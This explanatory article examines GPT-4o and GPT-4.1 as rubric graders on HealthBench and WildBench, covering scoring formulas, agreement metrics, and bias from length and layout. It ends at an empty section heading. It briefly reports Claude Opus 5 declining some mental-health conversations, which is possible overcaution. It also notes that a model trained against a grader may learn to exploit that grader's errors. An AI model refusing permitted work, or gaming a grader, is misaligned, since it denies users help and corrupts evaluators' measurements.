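# How reliable GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are as rubric graders, and how the form of an answer affects their verdicts

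## What a model grader does and how its errors are measured

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare language models. When each task has one right answer, such as a multiple-choice letter or a number, a short program can grade the answers. But many of the tasks people bring to these models, such as asking about a child's fever, requesting a cover letter, or working through a legal case with several defensible solutions, have too many good answers to list in advance. Each response has to be read and judged, and in many benchmarks a language model now does this. Research papers usually call this model an "LLM judge"; "grader" means the same thing.

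A grader often marks an answer against a rubric, which is a list of criteria. Each criterion is a single statement, such as that the answer tells the parent when to call a doctor. HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, uses rubrics, and its standard grader is OpenAI's GPT-4.1. WildBench, a collection of difficult requests from real users, was designed with an older OpenAI model, GPT-4 Turbo, as its grader and now often uses GPT-4o. A score on either benchmark depends on the accuracy of the grader's verdicts, which may be affected by how an answer is written as well as by what it advises.

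People originally graded open-ended examinations, and Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, describes the grader as historically the expensive part, which would not scale. Older automatic methods scored an answer by its similarity to a reference text. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of how people and machines grade legal answers, concludes that the evidence is against the validity of that approach and that it fails to credit sound answers that differ from the reference. Language models seemed to offer an alternative. Lin reports that on MT-Bench, an early test in which people had compared pairs of answers, GPT-4's verdicts agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. *Autorubric* (2026), which presents an open-source grading framework, calls model grading the current default for evaluating text at scale.

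### Three grading formats

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) distinguish three grading formats in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. In pairwise comparison, the grader receives two answers to the same task and picks the better one or declares a tie. Many of these verdicts together can rank models, but an answer can win without being good. In direct assessment, the grader scores a single answer on a fixed numerical scale. The score does not depend on a comparison with another answer, but one grader may give a 7 where another gives a 5. In rubric-based evaluation, the grader marks each criterion as met or not met, and a separate formula combines those verdicts into a score.

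According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), comparisons between answers are central to collecting preferences for training, while scores for single answers matter more in educational feedback and other uses that need an absolute standard. For single-answer grading, *Autorubric* separates holistic rubrics, which give one score over several criteria, from analytic rubrics, which break the evaluation into parts.

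Marking criteria one by one has become popular because a reader can see which criterion an answer failed and because, as Pombal and colleagues point out, the format removes two known problems, the influence of the order in which two answers appear and the uncertain meaning of a numeric scale. Order can still affect scores in other ways. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that when a rubric offers several score levels, graders tend to prefer levels at particular places in the list, with some models favouring the first option and others the last. When one prompt covered several criteria, their order also shifted the scores.

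A related effect is halo, in which a grader's general impression of an answer affects its marks for separate qualities. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models grade 2,377 student essays and found that using a separate request for each quality halved the effect. But each request costs money, and grading every criterion separately can take many requests. HealthBench, for example, has 48,562 distinct criteria.

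### GPT-4o and GPT-4.1

That arithmetic probably explains much of the two models' appeal. OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) reported that the model matched GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code at half the price and twice the speed, with a request limit five times as high. This made it an obvious replacement in benchmarks built around GPT-4 Turbo.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reports that the model costs 26% less than GPT-4o for a median query and scored 49.1% on the hard part of an internal instruction-following test, compared with 29.2% for GPT-4o. Early testers also found it more literal, which is arguably useful for applying a grading criterion as written.

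GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are far behind the best models of late 2026. *GPT-4o (May '24)*, a page from the model-testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives the launch version an estimated 7 points on the firm's Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests. The firm gave 66 points to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The two scores may come from different versions of the index, so the comparison is rough, but no plausible revision would close a gap that large. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-4.1* lists that model as deprecated and reports a score of 4.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult questions from many disciplines. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering.

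MultiChallenge, a test of instruction-following over long conversations, used GPT-4o to grade answers. In a footnote to the GPT-4.1 announcement, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o "frequently mis-scores" them. GPT-4.1's score rose from 38.3% to 46.2% when o3-mini, a small reasoning model, graded the answers instead. OpenAI published both scores for consistency with the public leaderboard. The same wish for comparable scores may help keep old graders in use. OpenAI (2026) withdrew GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT in February but announced no change for developers at that time.

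### Inconsistent, biased or invalid

A grader can mis-score answers in several ways, which need different remedies. It is inconsistent if it returns different verdicts on the same text. It is biased if its errors follow some feature of the answer, such as its length or its position in a pair. It is invalid if its scores track something other than the quality they are supposed to measure.

Inconsistency is the easiest of these to detect, since it takes only a second run. It depends heavily on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which models repeated their verdicts in more than 95% of cases at temperature 0, but in as few as 70% at temperature 1. Researchers can reduce this noise by grading each answer several times and taking the average or the majority verdict.

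Repeating a grader's judgments does not correct its bias. A grader that always prefers whichever answer comes first will repeat its verdicts perfectly and be wrong about half the time. Norman and colleagues found a milder form of this bias when they ran 21 graders on MT-Bench. They presented each pair of answers in both orders and measured how far the first position's share of wins was from one half. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, the highest of the 16 graders measured for it, but its position bias of 0.192 was the worst of all 21. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had much lower position biases, at 0.045 and 0.053 respectively.

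Sunkavalli reports the same separation between reproducibility and accuracy in essay grading. One or two gradings were enough for a highly reproducible score, but even with more gradings the models were less accurate than a second trained human rater on three of the four English essay sets. None of the twelve models came from OpenAI, but averaging cancels only errors that vary between runs, whichever model is used.

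Scores can be invalid for reasons other than bias. A grader may reproduce the general pattern of human marks without being able to tell strong work from weak. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) warns of this for tasks that require a holistic judgement and on which human markers disagree. A panel of graders can also agree on a wrong score. To guard against that, Lin included an empty answer sheet and a sheet of official answers among those to be graded. The empty sheet received zero in all 432 gradings and the official answers averaged 0.990 of full marks, which supports the scores at least at the two ends of the scale.

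Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measure a grader's validity with two probabilities. Invariance is the probability that a verdict stays the same after an edit that should not matter, such as harmless rewording, and sensitivity is the probability that it changes after an edit that should matter. A grader that always gives the same verdict has perfect invariance but is useless. In their experiment, graders judged whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence, and human annotators decided which edits changed the right verdict. With invariance held to at least 0.90, the seven graders averaged 0.945 on invariance and only 0.319 on sensitivity, so they missed about two thirds of the changes that mattered. This is one rather subtle task, and sensitivity may well be higher where a criterion concerns a plain fact. Still, the result is a good reason to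 distrust a test that measures only invariance.

### Surface form and the content-preserving edit

Surface form means the length, layout, tone, wording and fluency of an answer, as distinct from its content. Nagl lists length and surface style among the features that should not affect a grade in law, where grades should measure legal skill. A researcher can test whether these features affect a grader's marks by making a content-preserving edit, which changes the surface form but keeps every claim and piece of advice the same, and having the grader mark both versions. A difference in marks that persists over many such pairs and exceeds the grader's ordinary noise is evidence of bias.

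The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it preserves content. Turning three paragraphs of advice into a bulleted list alters almost every line but can leave the advice unchanged. Changing "this may be an allergic reaction" to "this is an allergic reaction" replaces only two words but makes a different medical claim. Chen and colleagues therefore leave hedging off their list of harmless edits and treat the removal of a hedge as a change in how strongly the writer commits to the claim. It is also hard to lengthen an answer without changing its content, because added explanation can easily include a new fact or warning that deserves credit.

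Errors are harder to identify when the rubric itself has a criterion about form, such as a requirement that the answer be under 100 words or use language that a patient without medical training can follow. An edit that doubles the length or adds jargon should then change the verdict. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, whether an edit preserves what the grader is measuring depends on the criterion, so a change of register preserves it when the criterion concerns the strength of a claim but not when it concerns tone. HealthBench has criteria on both communication tone and accuracy, so a fall in the total score after a change of style is ambiguous until someone checks which criteria's verdicts changed.

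### Measures of agreement

Most tests of a grader compare its verdicts with human labels, which is called meta-evaluation. Suppose physicians judge 100 criteria and find that 70 are met. The grader marks 63 of those 70 as met, along with 12 of the 30 that the physicians found unmet.

| | Grader: met | Grader: not met | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Physicians: met | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Physicians: not met | 12 | 18 | 30 |
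| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts on which the two sides agree, here (63 + 18) / 100 = 0.81. A grader can raise its accuracy by favoring the more common label. If it marked every criterion as met, regardless of the answer, its accuracy would be 0.70.

Macro F1 corrects for this by scoring each label separately. Of the grader's 75 "met" verdicts, 63 were right, a precision of 0.84. Physicians gave 70 "met" verdicts, and the grader matched 63 of them, a recall of 0.90. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.87. For "not met", the precision is 18 out of 25 and the recall is 18 out of 30, which gives an F1 of 0.65. Macro F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, about 0.76, so the rarer label counts as much as the more common one. The grader that always answers "met" has an F1 of 0.82 for "met" and zero for "not met", which gives a macro F1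 of 0.41.

Cohen's kappa takes a different approach and subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.81. The expected agreement, pₑ, is calculated from how often the physicians and the grader use each label. Physicians choose "met" 70% of the time and the grader 75%, so by chance they would agree on "met" in 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525 of cases and on "not met" in 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075. That makes pₑ = 0.60 and kappa 0.21 / 0.40, or about 0.53, which means the grader's agreement with physicians is a little over halfway between chance and perfect. The grader that always answers "met" has a kappa of zero.

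On JudgeBench, where each pair of answers has an objectively correct choice, Norman and colleagues measured accuracies of 0.667 for GPT-4o and 0.751 for GPT-4.1. Corrected for chance, these become kappas of 0.309 and 0.487. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached a kappa of 0.875. On MT-Bench, the researchers found a raw agreement of about 0.83 and a kappa of 0.451 for both OpenAI models. They attribute the gap to chance, which can explain only part of it. If chance accounted for a third of agreements, as they estimate, a raw agreement of 0.83 would still give a kappa near 0.75. The raw figure also excludes pairs that people called ties, and leaving them out probably explains much of the rest of the gap.

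None of these measures shows which kinds of answers the errors occur in. Accuracy, macro F1 and kappa would be the same if all 12 of the wrongly granted criteria in the table came from long answers. The total number of criteria marked as met can also mislead. A grader that wrongly granted 15 criteria and wrongly denied 15 others would match the physicians' total of 70 but agree with them on only 70 of the 100 verdicts.

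The usual measure for numeric scores is the intraclass correlation. In the form that Lin uses, it is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers rather than differences between graders. A value of 1 means that the graders are interchangeable, and 0 means that a score depends on who graded the answer. Ordinary correlation ignores shifts in the scale, as *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes. If one grader always scores ten points below another, their scores still correlate perfectly. Sunkavalli found a large effect of this kind among twelve models grading Portuguese essays out of 1,000 points. The models had similar correlations with human scores, between .47 and .56, but the harshest and most lenient were 219 points apart.

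The intraclass correlation falls when the answers all score alike. Lin obtained 0.466 on exam questions that had no published rubric, against 0.94 or more on the other questions. The graders disagreed by about as much as they did on questions with detailed rubrics, but they gave nearly every answer the same mark, which left little real variation to detect. Agreement figures therefore depend on the set of answers being graded. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) cites a review of 49 studies of automated marking in which weighted kappa, a version of kappa that penalises small disagreements less than large ones, ranged from 0.45 to 0.99.

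Human labels are also imperfect. Nagl cites a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide, and a single professor's grades had an intraclass correlation of .58 with those of the others. In a recent benchmark of German case solutions, three reviewers working independently reached .63. In the 1968 study, the average of all 17 professors' grades had a reliability of .96, so a model grader's measured agreement with people also depends on whether the reference is one person's label or a panel's consensus.

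## How GPT-4.1 scores an answer on HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 to test how language models respond to realistic health questions. The company worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries to create it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, the benchmark contains 5,000 conversations covering 26 medical specialties and 49 languages. Each conversation ends with a message from the user, and the model under test writes the reply.

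Physicians wrote a separate rubric for every conversation, and each of the 48,562 criteria is worth between −10 and +10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used the benchmark to grade the AI-written summaries that appear above Google's search results. In one of its examples, an answer earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections. In another, an answer loses 8 points for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose. The median question in the paper's sample had 12 criteria, and about 30% of all criteria described something an answer should avoid.

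Each criterion belongs to one of five axes, according to the quality it tests. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, which documents a public implementation, reports that 39% of criteria test completeness, 33% accuracy, 16% context awareness, 8% communication quality and 4% instruction following. The conversations fall into seven themes: emergency referrals, global health, context seeking (noticing that information is missing), health data tasks such as writing clinical notes, expertise-tailored communication, responding under uncertainty, and response depth.

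OpenAI also publishes two smaller versions of HealthBench. HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 difficult conversations. HealthBench Consensus contains 3,671 conversations and reuses just 34 criteria across them, which describe important behaviours on which physicians agreed. In a chart OpenAI published for its gpt-oss models, seven models scored between 32.0% and 59.8% on the full set, between 0.0% and 31.6% on Hard, and between 82.6% and 92.8% on Consensus. GPT-4o had the lowest score on both the full set and Hard.

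### From verdicts to a score

The grading code sends GPT-4.1 a separate request for each criterion. The request contains the conversation, ending with the answer, and the criterion with its point value in front of it, but not the rest of the rubric. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese adaptation of the benchmark, points out that the grader can see from the point value whether the points are positive or negative. GPT-4.1 returns a short explanation and a verdict of true or false.

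Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *HealthBench-Psych*, a study of the benchmark's mental-health conversations, reprint the grading prompt in full. It has three rules that matter for borderline answers:

- If a criterion has several parts, the answer must satisfy all of them.
- If a criterion introduces examples with words such as "for example" or "including", the answer need not mention all of those examples. The prompt describes a criterion about the side effects of iron tablets, "such as nausea, vomiting, and constipation". An answer that mentions only cramps still meets it.
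- If a criterion describes a fault, "met" means that the fault is present. A good answer should therefore receive "not met" on every negative criterion.

The code then adds up the points of all the criteria marked as met and divides by the total of the positive points. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) writes this out as a formula, which for a rubric of m criteria amounts to:

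s = (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₘzₘ) / P

Here w is the value of a criterion, z is 1 if the grader marks it as met and 0 if not, and P is the sum of the positive values. Negative criteria can lower the numerator but don't affect P, so a perfect answer scores 1 and a bad one can score below 0. The benchmark score is the mean over all conversations, or 0 if that mean is negative. Negative scores for individual answers are left unchanged when the mean is calculated.

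The order of those last two steps can change a model's score. If a model scores 0.6 on one answer and −0.4 on another, HealthBench gives it a mean of 0.1. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) adapts the formula for questions about clinical evidence but raises each negative answer score to 0 before averaging, which would give the same model 0.3. Occasional dangerous answers therefore lower a model's score less in this version.

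Clipping the mean hides differences between weak models. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) compares methods for training models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Almost every method scored exactly 0 on HealthBench Hard, so the study had to add an unclipped score to tell them apart.

The original code runs GPT-4.1 at a temperature of 0.5, so some verdicts are likely to change from one run to the next, but the average score can still be stable. When Flathers and colleagues repeated OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-4.1 on all of HealthBench Hard, they got 0.157, against a published score of 0.16. Hisada and colleagues had a different grader, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, grade the same answers twice against the same criteria, and 7.3% of its verdicts changed.

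### A worked example

Inspect Evals illustrates the calculation with a 45-year-old woman who has type 2 diabetes. Her doctor wants her to start insulin, but she is afraid of needles and of low blood sugar. The rubric has six criteria:

| Criterion | Points | Verdict | Points awarded |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Explains why the doctor recommends insulin | +5 | met | 5 |
| Gives instructions for safety monitoring | +7 | met | 7 |
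| Addresses the fear of needles | +6 | met | 6 |
| Recommends consulting a professional about dosing | +4 | met | 4 |
| Fabricates clinical information | −8 | not met | 0 |
| Gives an overly complex technical explanation | −2 | not met | 0 |

The answer earns 22 of 22 points, a score of 1. (The example is only illustrative. Some of its criteria carry the label "safety", which is not one of HealthBench's axes.)

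Now suppose the answer stays the same but the grader makes one mistake. If it wrongly marks the explanation as overly complex, the score falls by 9 percentage points to 20/22, or 0.91. If it instead wrongly finds a fabrication, the score falls by 36 percentage points to 14/22, or 0.64. The same mistake has a larger effect when the rubric has fewer positive points. With only 8 available, the mistake about complexity would lower the score by 25 percentage points.

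One such mistake barely changes the overall benchmark score, because the code averages 5,000 answers, but repeated mistakes in the same direction add up. If every rubric resembled this one and the grader wrongly penalised complexity in one answer out of ten, a model's score would fall by 0.9 percentage points. That is more than half the gap between the first and fifth models in Flathers and colleagues' ranking, which scored 0.627 and 0.610. A model that writes in a more technical style might lose these points while its competitors do not.

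### Where the form of an answer can enter

Some HealthBench criteria assess the form of an answer, including those for communication quality. Two of the seven themes, expertise-tailored communication and response depth, also concern how well an answer suits its reader, and together they account for 1,279 of the 5,000 conversations. HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's newer benchmark of questions from clinicians, also rewards more than medical content. *Position* (2026), which argues that medical AI research neglects treatment outcomes, classifies 150 of the benchmark's 1,135 criteria as non-medical, including those for formatting and requests for missing information.

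Communication criteria seem to measure something distinct from medical knowledge. Hisada and colleagues ranked 18 models on each axis and compared those rankings with the overall one using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was between 0.71 and 0.78 for the knowledge axes but only 0.33 for communication. But communication quality accounts for only 8% of the criteria, so if form has a large effect on HealthBench scores, most of it probably comes through verdicts on accuracy and completeness.

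A grader is easier to sway when a criterion is vague. The grading prompt uses "Is overly verbose" as an example of a criterion, and GPT-4.1 has to decide how many words are too many. Two competent physicians or two graders could easily disagree about that, or about whether an answer is "overly complex."

*OPD Before RL* (2026), a study of training methods, reprints criteria from a HealthBench rubric that show other difficulties in grading. The user has neck pain from leaning over a phone and wants to improve their posture. One criterion gives 9 points for direct instruction on both relieving the symptoms and improving posture. Under the rule for criteria with several parts, an answer that covers only posture should earn nothing. But a posture exercise may also relieve the pain, and the grader has to decide whether the answer must say so.

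Another criterion in the same rubric deducts 5 points if the answer does not advise seeking professional help when symptoms such as tingling or weakness get worse. This is a double negative, so an answer that gives the advice must receive "not met". It is also unclear how to grade an answer that says only "see a doctor if it gets worse", which arguably covers every symptom on the list without naming any.

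Penalties for omissions also explain how an empty answer can score below zero. Claude Opus 5 refused to answer 10 of the 610 conversations in HealthBench-Psych. Flathers and colleagues graded the empty replies as they stood, and one received −0.34. Gumus found a less defensible result when he tested a local grader and a different rubric with empty answers, which should not have met any criterion. The grader marked a penalty for refusing to answer as met on 14 of 30 questions, apparently because it counted an empty answer as a refusal. The error disappeared when Gumus reworded the criterion to require an explicit refusal.

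Agnoli and colleagues write that an answer can meet a criterion through paraphrase, implication or partial coverage, which is looser than the prompt's rule that every part must be present. But graders can also be quite literal. One criterion in the Japanese benchmark gives 9 points for telling a user with chest pain to call 119, Japan's emergency number. Of 54 answers, 48 met it. The other six advised calling an ambulance or going to an emergency department but omitted the number, and the grader gave them no credit.

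Layout could plausibly affect the verdict in such cases, because a warning under its own heading is easier to match to a criterion than the same warning implied halfway through a paragraph. This may have lowered the scores of physicians' own answers. Inspect Evals lists a score of 0.13 for physicians who wrote without AI assistance, below the 0.16 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model. The Decoder notes OpenAI's caution that doctors do not usually write chat-style replies to medical questions. The gap therefore probably reflects the kind of answer the rubrics reward more than a difference in medical knowledge.

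Some errors come from the rubric itself, and a grader that applies a faulty criterion exactly as written will still produce a bad score. While adapting 79 conversations, Hisada and colleagues found a criterion that takes away 8 points for telling a user what to do while an ambulance is on its way, even though this is good advice. Another rubric, for a breastfeeding mother on an antidepressant, gives 7 points for suggesting that she might split or skip doses and takes away 10 for recommending that she do so without first consulting her psychiatrist. They did not choose the conversations at random, so the overall frequency of such defects is unknown.

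### Which graders researchers use

OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, and several recent studies keep it as a grader for that reason or for comparability. Agnoli and colleagues used it to check Google's summaries against 41,180 criteria. Flathers and colleagues made it one of three graders, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* uses GPT-4.1 both to reward models during training and to score them afterwards. Using the same grader removes any mismatch between the two stages, but a model may then learn to exploit GPT-4.1's particular errors.

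Some evaluators grade with GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper OpenAI model. Inspect Evals uses it by default, so anyone who runs its HealthBench test without changing the settings does not get the standard grader. Its maintainers call the model outdated but kept it because a meta-evaluation of three candidate graders showed no statistically significant difference. *Judging the Judges* (2026) also uses GPT-4o-mini, which had been one of its training graders. To check whether this overlap explained the results, the study regraded the same answers with GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family.

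A provider's restrictions can also affect which grader a researcher uses. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) reports that OpenAI's content filter rejected every HealthBench grading request sent to GPT-5.5. The study used GPT-4.1-mini instead and wrongly described it as HealthBench's reference grader. The reference grader is the full GPT-4.1.

Open-weight models, which researchers can download and run, are another common choice. Hisada and colleagues chose Qwen3.8-27B partly because they could run it in their own laboratory. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) replaces GPT-4.1 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro but keeps the original prompt. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a method for building clinical models, uses Google's Gemma-4-31B. It warns that its scores are not directly comparable with published ones because Gemma grades more leniently.

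OpenAI's newer benchmark, HealthBench Professional, replaces GPT-4.1 as the grader with GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort, a setting that limits how long the model works on a problem before answering. *InclusionMed* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, used the same grader on 525 cases and applied HealthBench Professional's adjustment for answer length. It left out the original HealthBench because that benchmark did not separate current models well enough. The standard deviation of eight models' scores was no more than 4 points, so even a modest grading bias could change their ranking.

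### What papers disclose

With so many graders in use, a HealthBench score is hard to interpret unless the paper explains how the researchers obtained it. At a minimum, the paper should name the grader, but even a name can be ambiguous. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* describes its grader as "GPT-4", which could mean the original 2023 model or, loosely, one of its successors. Flathers and colleagues give a dated version, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, and state that they lowered the temperature from 0.5 to 0 to make the verdicts reproducible.

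Hisada and colleagues go further by identifying the exact version of OpenAI's code from which they took the prompt and disclosing that they moved the conversation and criterion closer to the end of the prompt. They also report that when the grader returned an unreadable reply, the code tried up to ten more times and then excluded the answer. These details can affect a score. For example, counting a failed request as "not met" would lower the score for reasons unrelated to the answer.

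Papers should also make clear whether they repeated the answers, the grading, or both. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) asked Gemini 3.8 Flash for three verdicts on each criterion and took the majority. Hisada and colleagues generated three answers to each conversation but graded each answer once in their main comparison. *InclusionMed* reports eight runs per case. Generating several answers gives a better estimate of a model's average performance, but it does not measure how often the grader would give a different verdict on the same text.

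### Predicting verdicts from the criterion alone

A verdict should depend on both the criterion and the answer. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested how well they could predict verdicts from the criterion alone. Four small models answered HealthBench questions, and Qwen2.5-7B graded the answers. The researchers then trained a classifier on the text of the criteria and the grader's verdicts, without giving it any conversations or answers.

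The classifier predicted the verdicts much better than chance. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates for "met" and "not met", ranged from 0.80 to 0.88 across the four models, compared with 0.50 for guessing. But for two of the four models, always predicting the more common verdict would have given higher plain accuracy than the classifier did.

Bagaria and colleagues conclude that the wording of a criterion may influence the grader independently of the answer. But criteria also differ in difficulty. Many answers will recommend seeing a doctor, while few will give the exact dose of a second-choice drug. A classifier could therefore learn to predict many of a perfect grader's verdicts from the criteria alone, without seeing the answers.

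The researchers recognised this problem and ran two further tests. In the first, they had another model write pairs of answers, one intended to meet a criterion and one intended to violate it. Qwen2.5-7B gave the expected pair of verdicts in only 186 of 493 cases. It gave both answers the same verdict in 219 cases and reversed the expected verdicts in 88. Difficulty cannot explain these errors, since both answers in a pair were graded against the same criterion. The researchers inspected the pairs by hand, but some answers may still not have met or violated the criterion as intended. Even so, the result is strong evidence that this grader is unreliable.

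The second test reversed the criterion and kept the answer fixed. The verdict changed as expected for only 16.8% of the answers from one model and 32.2% of those from another. This result is harder to interpret because 82.4% of the first model's answers received "not met" both times, which can be correct. For example, an answer that never mentions antibiotics meets neither "recommends antibiotics" nor "advises against antibiotics".

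Hisada and colleagues estimated a smaller effect of wording, again with a Qwen grader, though a newer and larger one. When they compared two Japanese translations of a criterion that differed in phrasing but not in substance, 10.7% of the verdicts on identical answers changed, against 7.3% when the text was exactly the same. Rewording seems to have changed only slightly more verdicts than chance variation between runs did.

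None of these experiments tested GPT-4.1. It may share some of Qwen2.5-7B's weaknesses, but the failures of a much smaller model are poor evidence of that. A fairer test would be to train two classifiers that see only the criteria, one to predict GPT-4.1's verdicts and the other to predict physicians' verdicts on the same answers. If both sets of verdicts were equally predictable, difficulty would be the likely explanation. If GPT-4.1's were much more predictable, that would be a reason to suspect that its verdicts depended too little on the answers.

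## How GPT-4o scores an answer on WildBench

WildBench asks its grader for one overall judgement of an answer, so its verdicts are harder to explain than those on HealthBench, where a reader can trace each lost point to a criterion. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways of turning these judgements into a score. WB-Score grades each answer by itself, and WB-Reward compares it with answers from other models. GPT-4o can apply the prompts and formulas written for GPT-4 Turbo, so a researcher who switches to it only has to change the model name in the grading code.

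### The tasks and their checklists

The benchmark's 1,024 tasks come from WildChat, a collection of one million conversations between real users and chatbots. Lin and colleagues kept English conversations of at most five turns, discarded toxic exchanges and near-duplicates, and took only the last conversation from each device. GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus then rated each task's difficulty, and the researchers dropped those that all three models rated easy. They drew 1,500 of the remaining tasks at random, and human reviewers removed the nonsensical ones. The researchers also arranged for WildChat's public release to omit the benchmark's tasks, to keep them out of training data.

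The resulting requests are long and often messy. They average 979 characters, or about 3,400 with the earlier conversation included. One user has received the same faulty spreadsheet formula twice and asks for an alternative. Another wants a "poetic" essay of more than 1,200 words on the impact of the G20 summit, with plenty of data and some references to ancient Indian history.

Each task has a checklist of 5 to 10 questions. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus each drafted checklists, and the researchers combined both versions to reduce the influence of either model. People then checked that the questions were clear and relevant. The paper prints six questions for the G20 essay, and three concern form: whether the essay has more than 1,200 words, whether its language is beautiful and poetic, and whether its structure is clear and logical. A grader that rewards length or style on this task may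 be following the user's instructions.

The checklist guides the grader but does not determine the score. The grading prompt includes all the questions at once, with the instruction "do not limit your assessment to the checklist." The grader doesn't have to give a separate verdict on each question, and the questions carry no points. An answer could therefore satisfy the whole checklist and still get a mediocre grade because the grader marked it down for something else. This helps when a checklist omits something important, but it also means that surface form can affect the grade in ways that no criterion records.

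### WB-Score

For WB-Score, the grader reads the conversation, the answer and the checklist. It first writes an analysis of the answer's strengths and weaknesses and then gives a grade from 1 to 10. The prompt describes five bands:

- 1–2: very poor, and makes no sense
- 3–4: poor, and does not help the user in a meaningful way
- 5–6: fair, but with problems such as factual errors or missing information
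- 7–8: good, but could be better
- 9–10: perfect

The code subtracts 5 from each grade S, doubles the result and averages over all tasks:

WB-Score = mean of (S − 5) × 2

Three answers with grades of 8, 6 and 4 become 6, 2 and −2, which average to a score of 2. Lin and colleagues chose 5 as the zero point because it stands for a borderline acceptable answer. They suggest that rescaling helps separate capable models, but it only stretches the gaps between them and adds no information.

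The formula gives at most 10, but the paper's leaderboard lists GPT-4o at 65.3, so the published scores are evidently multiplied by ten. GPT-4o's score therefore corresponds to an average grade of about 8.27. Gemma 2B, a very small Google model at the bottom of the table, scored 6.2, which corresponds to an average grade of 5.31. The average grades of all the models in the table fall within a range of three points.

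Small shifts in grading matter on this scale. GPT-4o led GPT-4 Turbo by 0.6 leaderboard points, or 0.03 of a grade point. Giving GPT-4 Turbo one extra grade point on one answer in 33, perhaps because of the layout, would have erased that lead.

### WB-Reward and the tie rule

For WB-Reward, the grader compares the tested model's answer with a baseline model's answer to the same task. It analyses both, lists how each is better, and chooses one of five outcomes. The tested model receives +1 if its answer is much better, +0.5 if it is slightly better, 0 for a tie, −0.5 if it is slightly worse and −1 if it is much worse. The prompt includes an instruction to use ties sparingly.

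WB-Reward uses three baselines of different strength, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 2 70B, because a comparison with one model can be noisy. The final score is the average over all three, which the leaderboard multiplies by 100. GPT-4o scored 1.5 against GPT-4 Turbo, 46.3 against Haiku and 59.3 against Llama 2, for an average of 35.7. WB-Score costs about $5 per model to run, and WB-Reward costs three to four times as much.

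Earlier studies had found that model graders tend to prefer longer answers. AlpacaEval 2, a rival benchmark, estimates and removes the effect of length with a regression. WildBench has a simpler length adjustment, which turns a slight win into a tie if the winning answer is more than K characters longer than the losing one. With K = 500, which is roughly 80 words of English, it works like this:

| Verdict | Extra length of the winner | Reward without the rule | Reward with the rule |
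|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tested model slightly better | 600 characters | +0.5 | 0 |
| Tested model slightly better | 400 characters | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Tested model much better | 600 characters | +1 | +1 |
| Baseline slightly better | 600 characters | −0.5 | 0 |

In the first row, the tested model loses half a point because its answer is 600 characters longer. In the last row, the same rule keeps a concise model from losing half a point to a longer baseline answer.

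Clear wins keep their full value however long the winning answer is, so the rule has no effect when extra length leads the grader to rate an answer much better rather than slightly better. WB-Score has no length adjustment.

The rule also applies regardless of why one answer is longer. Suppose one G20 essay has 1,250 words and the other has only 1,000, fewer than the user explicitly asked for. The first is probably about 1,500 characters longer, so if the grader finds it slightly better, the rule cancels its win, even though it may have won because it was long enough.

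Users of the WildBench leaderboard can choose their own K, and setting it to infinity turns the rule off. The paper's main results table, where GPT-4o scores 35.7, uses no length adjustment.

### The original validation

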